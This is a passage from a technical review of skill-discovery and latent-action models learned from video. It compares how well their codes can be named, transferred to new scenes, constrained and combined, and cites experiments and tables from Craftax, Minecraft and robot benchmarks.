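They tested the segments against labels from a script that tracked game events, such as a log appearing in the inventory. The score is the number of frames a segment shares with its label, divided by the number that either covers. If the label covers frames 1 to 10 and the segment covers frames 6 to 15, the score is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. The first three columns use a single matching of codes to labels for all recordings, so a code has to keep its meaning from one recording to the next. The last column uses the best matching for each recording separately. OMPN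 and CompILE are earlier methods that also received the actions and the correct order of subtasks.

| Recordings | HiSD | OMPN | CompILE | HiSD, matched afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax, wood and stone in any order | 58% | 72% | 74% | 68% |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, fixed order | 65% | 26% | 40% | 67% |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, varying order | 56% | 21% | 29% | 63% |
| Craftax, mixed goals | 53% | 34% | 41% | 71% |
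| Minecraft, 14 kinds of skill | 33% | 8% | 5% | 43% |
| Minecraft, 44 kinds of skill | 12% | 7% | 2% | 49% |

HiSD did better than the earlier methods on every set except the simplest, with less help. On Minecraft, some of the gap may arise because Harvey and colleagues tuned the earlier methods by hand and HiSD by an automatic search. The last row matters most for naming, because HiSD's segments fit the labels fairly well within one recording, but a single list of names for all 500 recordings fits badly. Some of this difference arises because matching the 44 codes to labels afresh for each recording gives them many chances to fit by luck. Even so, names chosen from one recording would often be wrong for the next.

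The grammar magnifies these errors. When the pickaxe task had a fixed order, Sequitur needed one tree to describe all 500 recordings from the scripted labels, but 36 trees from HiSD's segments. With 14 kinds of Minecraft skill, the scripted labels gave 151 different trees, while HiSD's segments gave a different tree for every recording, averaging 84 nodes instead of 21. Harvey and colleagues explain that Sequitur can't tolerate noise, so a single mislabelled segment prevents it from recognising a familiar sequence.

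The HiSD paper concludes that its method finds more "semantically meaningful" hierarchies than earlier methods. The evidence is the match with the scripted labels, a comparison with trees built from those labels, and the researchers' own reading of example trees. The paper acknowledges that the labels come from knowledge of the game and are not universal truths. The researchers also read the examples generously. In the fixed-order pickaxe task, the scripted labels gave a flat tree and HiSD gave a deeper one, which the paper describes as more informative. Nobody outside the project named a segment or predicted what a rule would do.

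Harvey and colleagues needed recordings with actions to turn the segments into skills an agent can run. They trained a policy to copy each segment, and each rule of the grammar became a longer option that runs its parts in order. In Craftax, an agent with these options came close to the maximum reward for making a wooden pickaxe after about 30,000 steps, while an agent with only single actions failed. In Minecraft, an agent with options from the grammar collected a log half the time, and one with options from the scripted labels did so every time.

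When Harvey and colleagues trained the options' policies on 200 recordings, an agent that chose among the separate skills earned 0.84 out of 1, while an agent with the grammar's sequences earned 0.11. With 250 recordings, the scores were 0.84 and 0.94. Harvey and colleagues attribute the failures with fewer recordings to errors that compound when one imperfect policy follows another. Most runs either solved the task or earned nothing, and the results varied erratically between sample sizes, so the exact number of recordings at which the sequences became better means little.

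### Do names for the parts describe the whole?

A person could describe a sequence of skills by combining their names, then test the description on new rollouts, as they would test the name of a single skill. None of these experiments did this, so we can only reason about when the combined names would describe the sequence accurately.

A list of skill names is most reliable when each skill starts in a state similar to those where its name has held before, and when it has few effects that its name leaves out. DADS's ant on an open floor comes close to meeting both conditions, because its skills take consistent routes and only the route matters to the task. DUSDi's components also come close in environments where the factors are separate. In Minecraft, the list fails before either condition matters, because the codes' names don't hold from one recording to the next.

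An agent can earn high reward even when the description of its behaviour is wrong. In the sequence of five skills with one retry each, the task succeeds 95% of the time, but the agent runs the five skills exactly as listed only 59% of the time. In the other successful runs, it takes extra actions that an overseer who approved the list has not approved.

A list of skill names can also be accurate and still omit an important outcome. For example, "push the cup left" can correctly describe four steps in a row even though the cup falls off the table. A predicted end state would show the fall, provided that the model tracks the cup. Smaller side effects also become more likely as the sequence gets longer. If each of five skills independently has a 5% chance of a side effect that its name doesn't cover, the sequence has a 23% chance of at least one.

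## How do latent action codes learned from video differ from discovered skills?

Harvey and colleagues could cut recordings into segments without knowing the actions, but they needed the actions to turn a segment into a skill an agent can run. Latent action models learn from video without recorded actions, so their codes get their meaning differently than skills do.

### Training a latent action model

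The model consists of two networks. The inverse model g receives two frames, o and o′, and returns a code z. The forward model f receives the first frame and the code, and has to rebuild the second frame. Training adjusts both networks together to lower the squared difference between the rebuilt frame and the real one:

z = g(o, o′)

loss = average of ‖f(o, z) − o′‖²

This loss does not refer to actions. If z had unlimited room, g could copy the whole second frame into it and f could copy it out. The loss would be zero, but z would not usefully describe what the player did. Designers therefore limit how much information z can carry. For example, Genie's colour frames of 160 by 90 pixels contain 43,200 numbers, but a choice among its eight codes carries at most log 8 = 2.08 nats, or 3 bits. The forward model already has the first frame, so z is best used to describe what changed. In a game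 with no random events, the shortest full description of the change is often the button the player pressed.

*Learning to Act without Actions* (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023) introduced this pairing of networks as LAPO. An earlier method, ILPO, inferred codes without an inverse model, and in their tests it often collapsed onto a few codes. LAPO's bottleneck is vector quantization, which replaces the inverse model's output with the nearest entry in a limited list of vectors. They trained LAPO on recordings of an expert agent playing 16 video games, with the actions removed. In many games, the codes formed clusters that matched the true actions. The clusters were more broken up in games where the camera follows the player, probably because the code also had to describe the scenery coming into view.

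Genie (2024) used the same idea with a much shorter list of eight vectors, so that people could play with the codes. After training, Bruce and colleagues discarded both networks and kept only the list. A separate video generator, trained on the inferred codes, then responds to the codes a player picks. Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to robots in *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, with a method called LAPA. They trained a model to predict the latent action from an image and an instruction, then fine-tuned it on a small number of recordings that include the robot's real actions.

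### Five differences from skills

| | Discovered skill | Latent action |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The agent that is learning | Whoever appears in the video |
| What the code must predict | The states the agent will visit, or its next movement | The next frame, or features of it |
| How long it lasts | A whole episode in training, often 10 to 100 steps in use | One step or a short fixed window |
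| Whether an agent can execute it | Yes, the policy turns it into actions | Only in generated video, until somebody trains a decoder |
| What grounds it | Running it and watching, or outside knowledge used in training | Examples labelled with real actions |

DADS comes closest to a latent action model, because its skill-dynamics network also predicts the next state from the current state and a code. DADS picks the code first and trains the agent to take steps that are predictable from it, whereas a latent action model trains its inverse model to choose a code that makes an already recorded step predictable. Some newer latent action models predict something other than pixels. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) predicts changes in image features and depth between the current frame and several later ones.

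Each latent action covers a short stretch of video. Genie's frames are a tenth of a second apart, so one second of play takes ten codes. LAPA's codes span a fixed number of frames. A person who could read every code would get a log such as "left, left, jump" and would still have to work out that the player was avoiding an enemy. Most methods also train on single transitions, but *ReLAP* (2026) trains on sequences, using the model's own earlier predictions as context for later ones.

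A latent action needs a decoder to move a robot, and training the decoder requires some data labelled with actions. In a simulated block-pushing task, Ye and colleagues trained on 181,000 recordings without actions and then on 1,000 with actions. The robot succeeded in 62% of familiar tasks, compared with 16% without the video training and 77% when the first stage used true actions. When the video came from real robots and the test was in simulation, the success rate was 34%, compared with 65% with true actions.

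In *ELA*, Hsu and Stone (2026) use codes that each stand for a short sequence of robot movements. They train the latent action model, policy and decoder together, so that the codes are easy both to predict and to translate into movements. The demonstrations labelled with actions therefore help to shape the codes as well as translate them. On ten long simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each, of which only five included actions, this raised one standard policy's success rate from 31% to 54%.

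### Setting a code and inferring one

A skill-discovery agent sets a code and then observes what follows, while a video model infers a code from what has already happened. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) notes that videos often don't show which action caused a change. As a result, a latent action can include changes that no agent caused.

Suppose a fixed camera films a robot arm in front of a window. Between two frames, the arm moves up or down and a cloud in the window moves left or right. The two movements are independent, and each direction is equally likely. The cloud covers more pixels, so failing to predict its direction adds 4 to the average squared error, compared with 1 for the arm. A video model with two latent action codes can describe only one of these movements. Training favours the cloud, because describing it leaves an error of 1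 instead of 4. With four codes the error falls to zero, but each code now stands for a pair such as "arm up, cloud left". These codes are entangled, so a user who wants the arm to go up also has to choose a direction for the cloud.

Now suppose a DIAYN agent controls the arm and has two codes. The training program draws the code at random before the arm moves, and the cloud drifts the same way whichever code it draws. The cloud therefore gives the discriminator no information about the code, and the agent can earn reward only by moving the arm differently for each code. The random draw works like random assignment in a drug trial, where a systematic difference between the groups must come from the treatment. A skill's code can still change several things at once, as with the steering and headlights in DUSDi's driving example, but the agent causes all of those changes.

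Natural video makes the problem worse. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* that the codes may capture noise such as leaves moving on trees. They also point out that "action" has a less clear meaning in such video, which includes movement by the person holding the camera, other people and passing cars. Ye and colleagues found that LAPA's codes captured camera and object movements, and suggested that this could help with tasks like navigation. But for an overseer, a code that mixes in the camera's movement is a poor guide to what the robot itself did.

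Latent action codes can also get the timing of an action wrong. If a player presses a button and the effect appears half a second later, the inverse model detects the change only when it becomes visible. Schmidt and Jiang therefore describe their policy as modelling the visible effects of actions rather than the actions themselves. Giving the networks more frames before and after the change would partly fix this.

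### Why the largest change enters the code

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, replace both networks with matrices, which lets them work out exactly what training produces. Each frame is a list of numbers, and

o′ = o + Xa + ε

where a is the action, the matrix X turns it into a change in the frame, and ε contains every other change. They show that if the changes are uncorrelated with the current frame, training is equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA) on the total change, Xa + ε. PCA is a standard statistical method that summarises data by the few directions in which they vary most. A code of n numbers keeps the n directions with the largest variance, and the remaining loss is the sum of the variances it discards. In the window example the variances are 1 for the arm and 4 for the cloud, so a code with one number records the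 cloud and leaves a loss of 1.

A change enters the code because of its size, whether or not an action caused it. If actions cause all the changes and the code has at least as many dimensions as the action, the code contains all the information about the action. Random sensor noise does little harm because it adds the same variance in every direction. Other people or moving objects can do much more harm. In a simulation with eight-dimensional actions, Zhang and colleagues made the other agents' effects twice as large as the actions' effects. The code captured the other agents' effects first, and no code size excluded them.

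The assumption that changes are uncorrelated with the current frame fails for recordings of experts. If a driver brakes at every red light, the forward model can predict the braking from the light in the first frame, so the code doesn't need to include it. In the simulations, the more predictable the recorded policy was, the less the code revealed about its actions. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend more exploratory recordings. DADS's exact objective has a similar weakness, since it doesn't reward a skill that the current state already reveals.

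Two additions to training help. The first is to apply the same random alteration to both of the inverse model's frames and a different one to the forward model's. This keeps parts of the first frame from leaking into the code, which the loss doesn't prevent because the forward model can cancel them out. A code that means "nothing moved" then means this in every scene. The second is a small set of labelled actions. In the simulations, labelling 1% of the data was enough for the codes to capture the actions despite large outside changes. The supporting proof is more limited, because it assumes that actions and outside changes affect the frame in separate directions and that the labels overwhelm the rest of the loss.

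These results are for linear models with continuous codes, while many practical systems use deep networks with a fixed list of codes. Even in the ideal case, the code recovers the action only up to a linear mixture. Reizinger and colleagues' theorem leaves a similar ambiguity for skills.

### When a code means the same thing everywhere

The meaning of a discrete code might depend on the scene. In *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, Lachapelle (2025) gives the example of a robot whose code 1 means "left" in one state and "right" in another, with code 2 meaning the opposite each time. The forward model receives the state, so it can still rebuild every frame correctly, and the loss doesn't rule this scheme out.

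Lachapelle studies a version of LAPO in which the inverse model assigns a probability q(z | o, o′) to each code:

loss = average of [‖f(o, z) − o′‖² + β × H(q)]

H(q) is the entropy of those probabilities and β is a positive constant. The extra term pushes the inverse model to be certain of a single code for each pair of frames. The theorem proves that each action then gets one code in every state, and that no two actions share a code, if four conditions hold:

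- For each action, a small change in the current frame makes only a small change in the next one.
- In every state, different actions have different effects.
- The states in which the recorded policy takes a given action form one connected region.
- For any two actions, the recordings include states where the policy may take either.

The third condition prevents the swap between left and right. Within a connected region, the inverse model can't change from code 1 to code 2 without being uncertain somewhere in between, which the entropy term penalises. If the recordings show left turns in two rooms and none in the space between them, the code for "left" could differ between the rooms. The fourth condition prevents two actions from sharing a code. Without it, if people always go left in room A and right in room B, code 1 can stand for both, because the forward model can tell the rooms apart.

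These conditions often fail. In the 4×4 grid from the discussion of mutual information, an agent in the bottom-left corner stays there whether it moves left or down, so the two actions have the same effect. The proof also assumes unlimited data, perfect training and a next frame that depends only on the current frame and the action, which rules out the drifting cloud. The designer does not need to know the exact number of actions, as long as there are at least as many codes as actions.

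Lachapelle presents the result as an explanation for why discrete codes work well in practice. On natural video, however, Garrido and colleagues found that discrete codes predicted the next frame hardly better than a model with no codes, while continuous codes with limited capacity did much better. The findings are compatible, because Lachapelle assumes a finite list of actions and no noise, and natural video meets neither assumption. Better prediction is also weak evidence that a code represents an action, since encoding background motion, such as a moving cloud, improves prediction too. Garrido and colleagues note that the lowest prediction error isn't always desirable.

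### Demonstrators who behave differently

*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) allows the environment to be random. The paper's example is a video of a television whose channel keeps changing. The video looks the same whether a viewer outside the picture is using a remote control or the television is broken and changing channels by itself.

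Schur proves that, in general, recordings of a single demonstrator can't answer this kind of question, even with unlimited data. Suppose the television has two channels and is equally likely to show either one next. The viewer might pick a channel at random and always get it, or pick at random and get the chosen channel only three quarters of the time. The video would have the same statistics in both cases.

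Recordings of several viewers can help if each recording identifies its viewer. If e stands for the viewer, then

P(o′ | o, e) = sum over actions a of P(o′ | o, a) × π_e(a | o)

Each action has the same effect for every viewer, and only the viewers' choices π_e differ. If the channel changes equally often for all viewers, the television is probably changing it on its own. If it changes in 10% of minutes for Ann and 60% for Ben, their actions must account for part of the difference.

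These percentages still fit more than one explanation. The television might never change by itself, with Ann pressing the button in 10% of minutes and Ben in 60%. Or it might change by itself in 10% of minutes, with Ann never pressing the button and Ben always pressing it, but the button working only 60% of the time. Schur's method chooses the explanation in which the actions' effects are most alike, which here is the second.

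This choice is correct only if the viewers differ enough. When there are just two actions, Schur's formal condition requires, in every state, one demonstrator who always takes the first action and another who always takes the second. Ann must never press the button and Ben must always press it. If Ann sometimes presses it, the method attributes some of her choices to the television. The method also assumes that the number of actions is known, that there are at least as many demonstrators as actions, and that no action's effect is a mixture of the others' effects. Finally, it assumes that the demonstrator's identity affects the next frame only through the action. Videos from different homes could violate this last assumption, since one viewer's television may be more faulty than another's.

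Under these assumptions, the method recovers the actions' effects and each demonstrator's choices, but not the original numbering of the actions. If the effects also vary smoothly over a connected set of states and the actions are distinguishable everywhere, the same numbering applies in every state. Schur turns the theory into a practical training objective, but the main text reports no experiments with it.

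Discovered skills may not be suitable demonstrators for this theorem, even though the code identifies the skill and every skill runs in the same environment. The theorem needs demonstrators who make different choices in the same state, but DIAYN rewards skills for visiting different states. Two skills that each stay in their own room would never share a state, so their choices couldn't be compared.

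### Numbering the codes

Both identifiability results for discrete latent actions leave open which code stands for which action. If each code has one meaning everywhere, one labelled example of each action is enough to match codes to actions. If a code's meaning depends on the state, the decoder has to learn different translations for different states, which takes more labels. Schmidt and Jiang saw signs of this in LAPO. With fewer than 256 labelled steps, their decoder matched an agent that had learned from reward for 4 million steps. With more labels, its performance levelled off below what they achieved by continuing to train in the game. They attribute this to codes whose meaning varied with the state, which the decoder did not receive as input.

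Skills are ambiguous mostly because different pairs of skills can score equally well, as in the 4×4 grid, and renumbering can't turn one pair into another. The theorems about latent actions avoid this by assuming that the video has a true list of actions for the codes to match. A video game has such a list, but a video of people in a kitchen doesn't, so an overseer can't use even a correct theorem to learn what the kitchen video's codes should mean.

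## Which lessons hold for latent action codes?

Experiments on latent action models from 2025 and 2026 let us check which lessons about skills also apply to codes learned from video.

A few lessons don't apply to latent action codes. Diversity rewards can teach a robot to fall over, but a latent action model learns from recordings without such a reward, so its codes describe falls only if the recordings include them. Option-critic's options tend to shrink to a single step, but each latent action covers a fixed stretch of video, so training can't shorten it. The problems of naming, grounding, constraining and combining codes remain.

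### Does a code do the same thing in another scene?

We can test a skill's name by running the skill from new starting states. The equivalent test for a latent action is to infer a code from one video and have the forward model apply it to another.

This test would mean little if the code contained a copy of the next frame, so Garrido and colleagues first checked for copying. They joined the beginning of one video to the end of another, creating an abrupt cut. If the code stored the whole next frame, the forward model could predict across the cut as well as anywhere else. They measured the error with LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look, where 0 means identical. At the cut, the error at least doubled for all six models they compared, rising from 0.20 to 0.50 for one. The codes therefore could not have stored whole frames, although the predictions after the cut contained a faint,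 poor-quality trace of the new scene.

They then ran a cycle-consistency test:

1. Infer a series of codes from video A.
2. Apply the codes to video B, which produces a new version of B.
3. Infer the codes again from this new version.
4. Apply the second set of codes to video A, and compare the result with the real video A.

The table shows results on Kinetics, a collection of human activity videos. Sparse codes are lists of numbers that training pushes towards zero, noisy codes are lists of numbers with random noise added, and discrete codes come from a fixed list. A model with higher capacity can fit more information into its codes.

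| Codes | Capacity | Error with the original codes | Error after the round trip | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Low | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20% |
| Sparse | High | 0.19 | 0.24 | 30% |
| Noisy | Low | 0.30 | 0.34 | 13% |
| Noisy | High | 0.20 | 0.26 | 34% |
| Discrete | Low | 0.32 | 0.33 | 3% |
| Discrete | High | 0.27 | 0.29 | 7% |

Discrete codes lost the least accuracy on the round trip, but this doesn't show that their meaning is the most consistent. They had hardly improved the prediction in the first place, and a forward model that ignored its codes would lose nothing. High-capacity sparse codes lost much more, but still gave better predictions after the round trip than discrete codes did before it.

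The test also can't detect a code whose meaning changes between scenes. In Lachapelle's example, code 1 means "left" in one state and "right" in another. If video A shows a movement to the left, the inverse model returns code 1. Applying code 1 to video B produces a movement to the right, for which the inverse model again returns code 1. Applying that code to video A gives a movement to the left, so the round trip succeeds even though the name "left" is wrong for video B. Someone has to look at what happens in video B to find the error.

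In one example, Garrido and colleagues applied codes from a video of a man moving left to a video of a flying ball, and the ball stopped and then moved left too. In another, they applied a walking man's codes to a scene with two people, and only the person closest to the walker's position in the picture started to move. A suitable name for these codes would therefore be "whatever is at this spot moves left across the picture". "The man walks left" would describe the first video correctly but not the others.

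The codes also depend on the camera. Garrido and colleagues trained a small controller network to translate known robot actions into codes. When the controller received only the action, it output a code that produced no movement. This is probably because the same arm movement can appear as leftward or rightward depending on which side of the table the camera is on, and a network trained to minimise squared error tends towards the average. The controller worked once it also received information about the preceding frames. So in this model, a robot action does not correspond to a single code.

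Two other papers swapped codes in a few examples. *ViPRA* (Routray, Pan et al., 2025) inferred four successive codes from a clip of upward movement and applied them to the first frame of a clip of downward movement. The generated video showed upward movement. A second example did the same for horizontal movement. *LAPT-Scale* (Xiang, Liu et al., 2026) replaced the codes of a target video with those of a donor video for three pairs of first-person human videos. The hands and objects changed direction relative to the camera, while the layout of the target scene mostly stayed the same. The researchers picked these five examples themselves, so the examples show that transfer can happen but not how often it works.

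ViPRA's codes are also hard to name one at a time, because each step gets several symbols from a set of eight. Routray and colleagues found that some symbols, including 0, 2 and 5, appeared more often in clips with certain directions of movement, but this depended on the symbols' positions in the sequence. The inverse model also receives the whole clip, so that it can use the surrounding frames to distinguish picking something up from putting it down. The same pair of frames could therefore get different symbols in different clips.

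Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of transfer in *One Prior, Two Dynamics*. Their method, O²LaF, starts both the inverse and the forward model from the same pretrained video generator and describes each change with 32 numbers. They took codes from 24 reference videos of camera movement and applied them to new scenes, 50 for each first-person video and 20 for each third-person one, producing 840 videos. A separate program then estimated the camera's path in each reference and generated video. This is a stronger test than a round trip because it measures the movement in the new scene, so a code that turned the camera left in one scene and right in another would do badly.

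O²LaF had the lowest errors of the three methods compared. For third-person videos, its rotation error was 0.33, against 0.70 for Olaf-World and 1.22 for an earlier method, AdaWorld. For first-person videos, the errors were 0.79, 1.30 and 2.06, respectively. These are averages over whole series of codes, so they don't show which codes transfer badly.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a round trip between human and robot videos, using 85 pairs of recordings from 20 tasks. The error for the human videos rose 32%, from 0.148 to 0.195. The error of an earlier model, DreamDojo, rose only 9%, but it started higher, going from 0.223 to 0.244. The discrete codes showed the same pattern.

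The evidence supports the lesson that a name has to be tested in new situations. Codes carry some of their effect into new scenes, but the effect depends on the camera and on where things are in the picture. In all these experiments, the person applying a code has seen the video it came from and so knows what to expect. Nobody was asked to name a code and then predict what it would do in a new scene, so the accuracy of such names is untested. Jiang and colleagues list improving the interpretability of their codes as future work.

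### Reading labels from codes

If a code has a consistent meaning, a simple program should be able to map it to a label. *CARE* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LIBERO Goal, a set of ten simulated robot tasks. They trained a classifier to predict a clip's label from its first frame and nine successive codes, and compared these inputs with others.

| Input to the classifier | Correct labels |
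|---|---|
| First frame | 31.0% |
| First frame, repeated ten times | 32.6% |
| First frame and nine LAPA codes | 64.1% |
| First frame and nine codes from another method, CoMo | 71.2% |
| First frame and the nine frames that follow | 80.4% |
| First frame and nine CARE codes | 84.2% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that their codes have "strong semantic interpretability". The result shows that the series of codes contains information about what the robot is doing, but it is weak evidence that anyone could say what an individual code means.

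A classifier that reads nine codes can be accurate even if each code is a poor guide to the task. Suppose there are two tasks, and each code independently indicates the right one 70% of the time. The majority of nine codes is then right 90% of the time, but a person who read just one code would still be wrong 30% of the time. The classifier's labels also describe tasks, while a name for a code should describe the code's effect. A classifier that learns that a series of codes means "put the bowl on the stove" has not learned which code moves the arm forward, or whether that code would do the same on another table.

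CARE has a further problem of its own. Its codes come from a language model that receives the current picture and a written instruction for the task, so they may only encode the instruction. That could explain why the codes beat the frames, which contain no text. Ju and colleagues' word counts for skill codes had the same weakness. A fairer test would give the system the wrong instruction, or none, and check whether the label still matched the movement.

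Camera movements provide clearer evidence. Jiang and colleagues trained a small network to recognise 15 categories of camera movement from O²LaF's codes, without changing the model that produces them. The network's average precision, a score out of 100 for how well it ranks the right clips above the wrong ones, was 81.2 averaged over the categories. Anticlockwise rolls were easiest, at 96.3, and upward shifts were hardest, at 56.2. The model that produces the codes trained without labels, and the categories describe the movement itself. Given labelled examples, a program can therefore name this type of change from the codes fairly well.

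Even when a label fits a code, the code may also contain information that the label doesn't cover. Jiang and colleagues replaced O²LaF's inverse model with one based on V-JEPA2, a video model that trains by predicting missing parts of video. A simple classifier recognised the camera controls best from this version's codes, at 88.6% for first-person videos and 96.1% for third-person ones, against 88.0% and 94.4% for the standard version. But the average colour of the original scene was also easy to predict from these codes. R² (the share of variation that a prediction accounts for) was between 0.51 and 0.82 for the three colour measures, against −0.30 to 0.22 for the standard version. A negative value means that the prediction is worse than always guessing the average. When Jiang and colleagues applied the V-JEPA2 codes to new scenes, the appearance of the original scene leaked into the picture.

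So a code that a classifier correctly labels "turn right" may also change how the room looks. This supports the lesson from skills that an accurate name can leave out side effects, and shows that probing for the wanted information isn't enough to find them. Despite the leak, the V-JEPA2 codes gave camera paths with a smaller position error than the standard version's in third-person videos, though their paths were less accurate in first-person ones.

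### What outside knowledge adds

Labels can help in two ways. Researchers can use them to translate codes after training, or to shape the codes during training.

Translating codes into actions takes few labels when the codes already separate the actions. In the test with camera controls, a classifier had to identify four controls at once, each with three settings, so a random guess would be right 1.2% of the time. With labels from one video, the classifier was right 73% of the time for first-person videos and 52% for third-person ones. With 50 labelled videos, it was right 88% and 94% of the time. Robot movements were harder to predict. From codes learned only on human videos, a linear model explained about 28% of the variation in a humanoid robot's wrist movements, nearly twice DreamDojo's 15%.

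*LeanWAM* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured what recorded actions add during training. Its model compresses a short robot clip into a code of 1,024 numbers, which has to help a frozen video generator predict what happens next. In the full version, the code also has to help another network reproduce the robot's recorded actions. The researchers had a vision-language model label 1,500 clips as reaching, grasping, lifting, transporting or placing. For each clip, they found the 15 most similar codes among clips from other tasks and checked how often the labels agreed.

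Neighbours agreed 70.7% of the time without action supervision and 78.5% with it, compared with about 20% for random neighbours. Most of the grouping therefore appeared without action labels, although the video generator and two other pretrained models had already helped to shape the codes. In a two-dimensional plot, grasping and placing stood apart even without action labels, while reaching, lifting and transporting were mixed together until action labels separated them better. Li and colleagues had recorded actions for all their training clips, so the experiment shows the value of full supervision but not how much a few labels would help.

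Outside knowledge can take forms other than action labels. Routray and colleagues used a pretrained network that estimates optical flow, the movement of each part of the picture from one frame to the next. They penalized their model during training when the movement in its predicted frames differed from the movement in the real ones. When they removed the penalty, the error of a small network that predicted the robot's actions from the codes rose from 0.84 to 0.92. The effective number of symbols in use, calculated like DIAYN's effective number of skills, rose from 5.01 to 5.63 out of 8. Routray and colleagues count a lower number as better, but a model that always used the same symbol would score 1, the lowest possible value, and its symbols would carry no information about movement. The change in prediction error is better evidence, though the penalty reduced that error by only about 9%.

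Training with the true actions can also make the codes depend less on the camera angle. In *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions*, Jeong, Chun and Kim (2026) filmed simulated robot tasks from 25 camera positions and trained on ten of them. Their method, VILA, trains the codes of two clips to be similar if their recorded action sequences are similar, whatever the camera angle. On a block-lifting task, VILA succeeded in 94.7% of attempts from the 15 unseen positions. CLASS, a method that also uses the recorded actions but applies them to a description of the whole scene, succeeded in 65.0%. On a harder coffee-making task, VILA succeeded in 12.7% and CLASS in 0.4%.

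The comparison with CLASS is informative because both methods had the same kind of help. But the success rates are only indirect evidence about what the codes mean. A direct test would check whether one movement filmed by two cameras gets the same code. The best results also came when the researchers let the encoder keep changing while the robot learned its task. With a frozen encoder, success at lifting the block from unseen positions fell to 60.7%. As with skills, a name given to a code before that stage would need to be tested again.

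The evidence supports the lessons that meaning comes from outside knowledge and that a modest amount of it can help. Optical flow and a few labelled videos both made codes easier to translate into actions. They also make groups of codes easier to name, but naming a single code still requires looking up which labelled examples lie nearby.

### Limiting behaviour through codes

Deleting a skill's code from the meta-controller's list may not prevent harm, and many robots trained with latent actions have no such list. Xiang and colleagues use their codes only as targets in the first stage of training, and the finished robot predicts its real movements directly. Li and colleagues also discard the parts that produce codes before they deploy the robot. Naming the codes would not help anyone control these robots once they are running.

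Codes do control what happens in a video generator that a user steers, or in a planner that simulates the future before it acts. The objections to deleting a skill's code apply there too, and the transfer experiments strengthen some of them. Garrido and colleagues' codes depend on the camera, so the code for pushing a cup off a table would change when the camera moved. ViPRA's symbols work in combination, so removing symbol 5 would affect many movements and might not prevent the harmful movement.

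A designer could instead limit the codes to a range, as Slack and colleagues did for skills in SAFER. Jiang and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues both train their codes to stay close to a bell-shaped distribution around zero, so a system could refuse codes far from zero. In SAFER, the range was useful because the model had trained on examples marked as unsafe. Without such examples, distance from zero mostly measures how unusual a movement is, and a harmful movement such as knocking over a cup may be quite ordinary.

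Garrido and colleagues' planner suggests a more practical way to set limits, though they didn't use it for this purpose. It searches through known robot actions, and the controller translates each one into a code so that the model can predict the result. A designer could forbid certain named actions before they are translated, or reject a plan if its predicted frames show something unsafe. As in the more promising methods for skills, the limits would apply to actions or outcomes, so no one would need to read the codes.

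In one of these experiments, Routray and colleagues found that policies that choose each movement from a fixed set of values produced sudden jumps, which sometimes triggered the emergency stop in the robot arm's hardware. They left these policies out of the tests on real robots and used one that outputs smooth movements.

None of the experiments described here deletes codes or restricts their range and then counts how often a robot does something forbidden. They therefore don't test whether the lessons about constraining hold for systems that act through codes.

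### Do sequences of codes compose?

The transfer experiments use sequences of codes, but each sequence comes from a single recording. ViPRA's examples have four codes in a row, and O²LaF's generated videos have up to 20. These experiments show that a forward model can replay a recorded series of changes in a new scene, but not that a person can combine "turn right" from one video with "move forward" from another and get what the two names describe.

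Garrido and colleagues' planner comes closer, because it builds sequences that nobody recorded. It looks for three successive actions that should bring a robot arm to a goal position. Its accuracy was similar to that of a model trained on robot actions from the start. But the score measures only how far the planned movements would leave the arm from the goal, so errors in separate steps could cancel out. Each code in the plan was also translated from an action that already had a name. The experiment shows that the model can predict the results of new sequences of known actions well enough to plan with them. It doesn't show whether anyone could plan by combining the codes themselves.

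Predictions also get worse as they get longer. Garrido and colleagues report that movements remained correct over a generated video while the appearance of objects degraded. Learning to predict sequences still seems to help a robot. ViPRA succeeded in 69.8% of simulated tasks when it learned to predict whole sequences of codes, and in 59.2% when it predicted one code and one robot action at a time. When Routray and colleagues instead had the robot predict future frames along with its actions during the last stage of training, success fell to 53.1%, which they attribute to errors that build up from one prediction to the next.

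Codes might also combine at the same moment, as in DUSDi, where each component of a skill's code controls one factor. The camera test gives partial evidence for this, since four separate classifiers could read the forward, sideways, turning and tilting controls from one O²LaF code. But reading four controls from a code is easier than changing one without affecting the other three.

Accurate names for parts of a movement may not describe the whole movement, but this is untested for latent actions. Jiang and colleagues' method of estimating camera paths could test it. A researcher could combine the codes for a right turn from one video with those for a forward movement from another, and run them in both orders in 50 new scenes. The resulting paths could then be compared with the two reference paths joined end to end. If the errors were about as large as for an unbroken recording, the names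 would also describe the combined movement. Xiang and colleagues leave combining codes over longer periods to future work, and warn that their codes may not match movements that a robot can control independently.

### Better scores as evidence of meaning

In the four-room maze, agents with more options reached the goal faster even though no option was a subtask. Researchers sometimes treat success rates as evidence that latent actions are meaningful. In *RepWAM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe changes between video frames with four numbers in what they call a semantic space. Their robots succeeded 89.3% and 88.4% of the time on the easy and hard versions of a simulated benchmark. They attribute stable grasps on real robots partly to these codes, which they say describe changes in the same space as the picture's content. That may be right, but the success rates don't show whether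 any of the four numbers has a meaning that a person could recognise.

ViPRA's results show that much of a robot's score can come from sources other than its latent action codes. Without any video pretraining, the robot succeeded in 52.1% of the simulated tasks. Pretraining to predict codes raised this to 59.4%, but pretraining to predict future frames, with no codes to interpret, raised it slightly more, to 60.7%. Pretraining on both raised it to 69.8%, so the codes did help.

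Xiang and colleagues found results that suggest scores and meaning are sometimes related. They trained five versions of their model, removing different parts of the training objective, and measured three things for each. Image fidelity measures how exactly the model rebuilds the next frame, in decibels. The third column gives the share of human actions that a simple classifier could recognise from the codes.

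| Training objective | Image fidelity | Actions recognised | Robot success, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy only | 33.98 | 67.5% | 74.2% |
| Without optical flow | 34.30 | 68.5% | 77.8% |
| Without perceptual similarity | 34.21 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Without semantic features | 34.15 | 69.8% | 84.1% |
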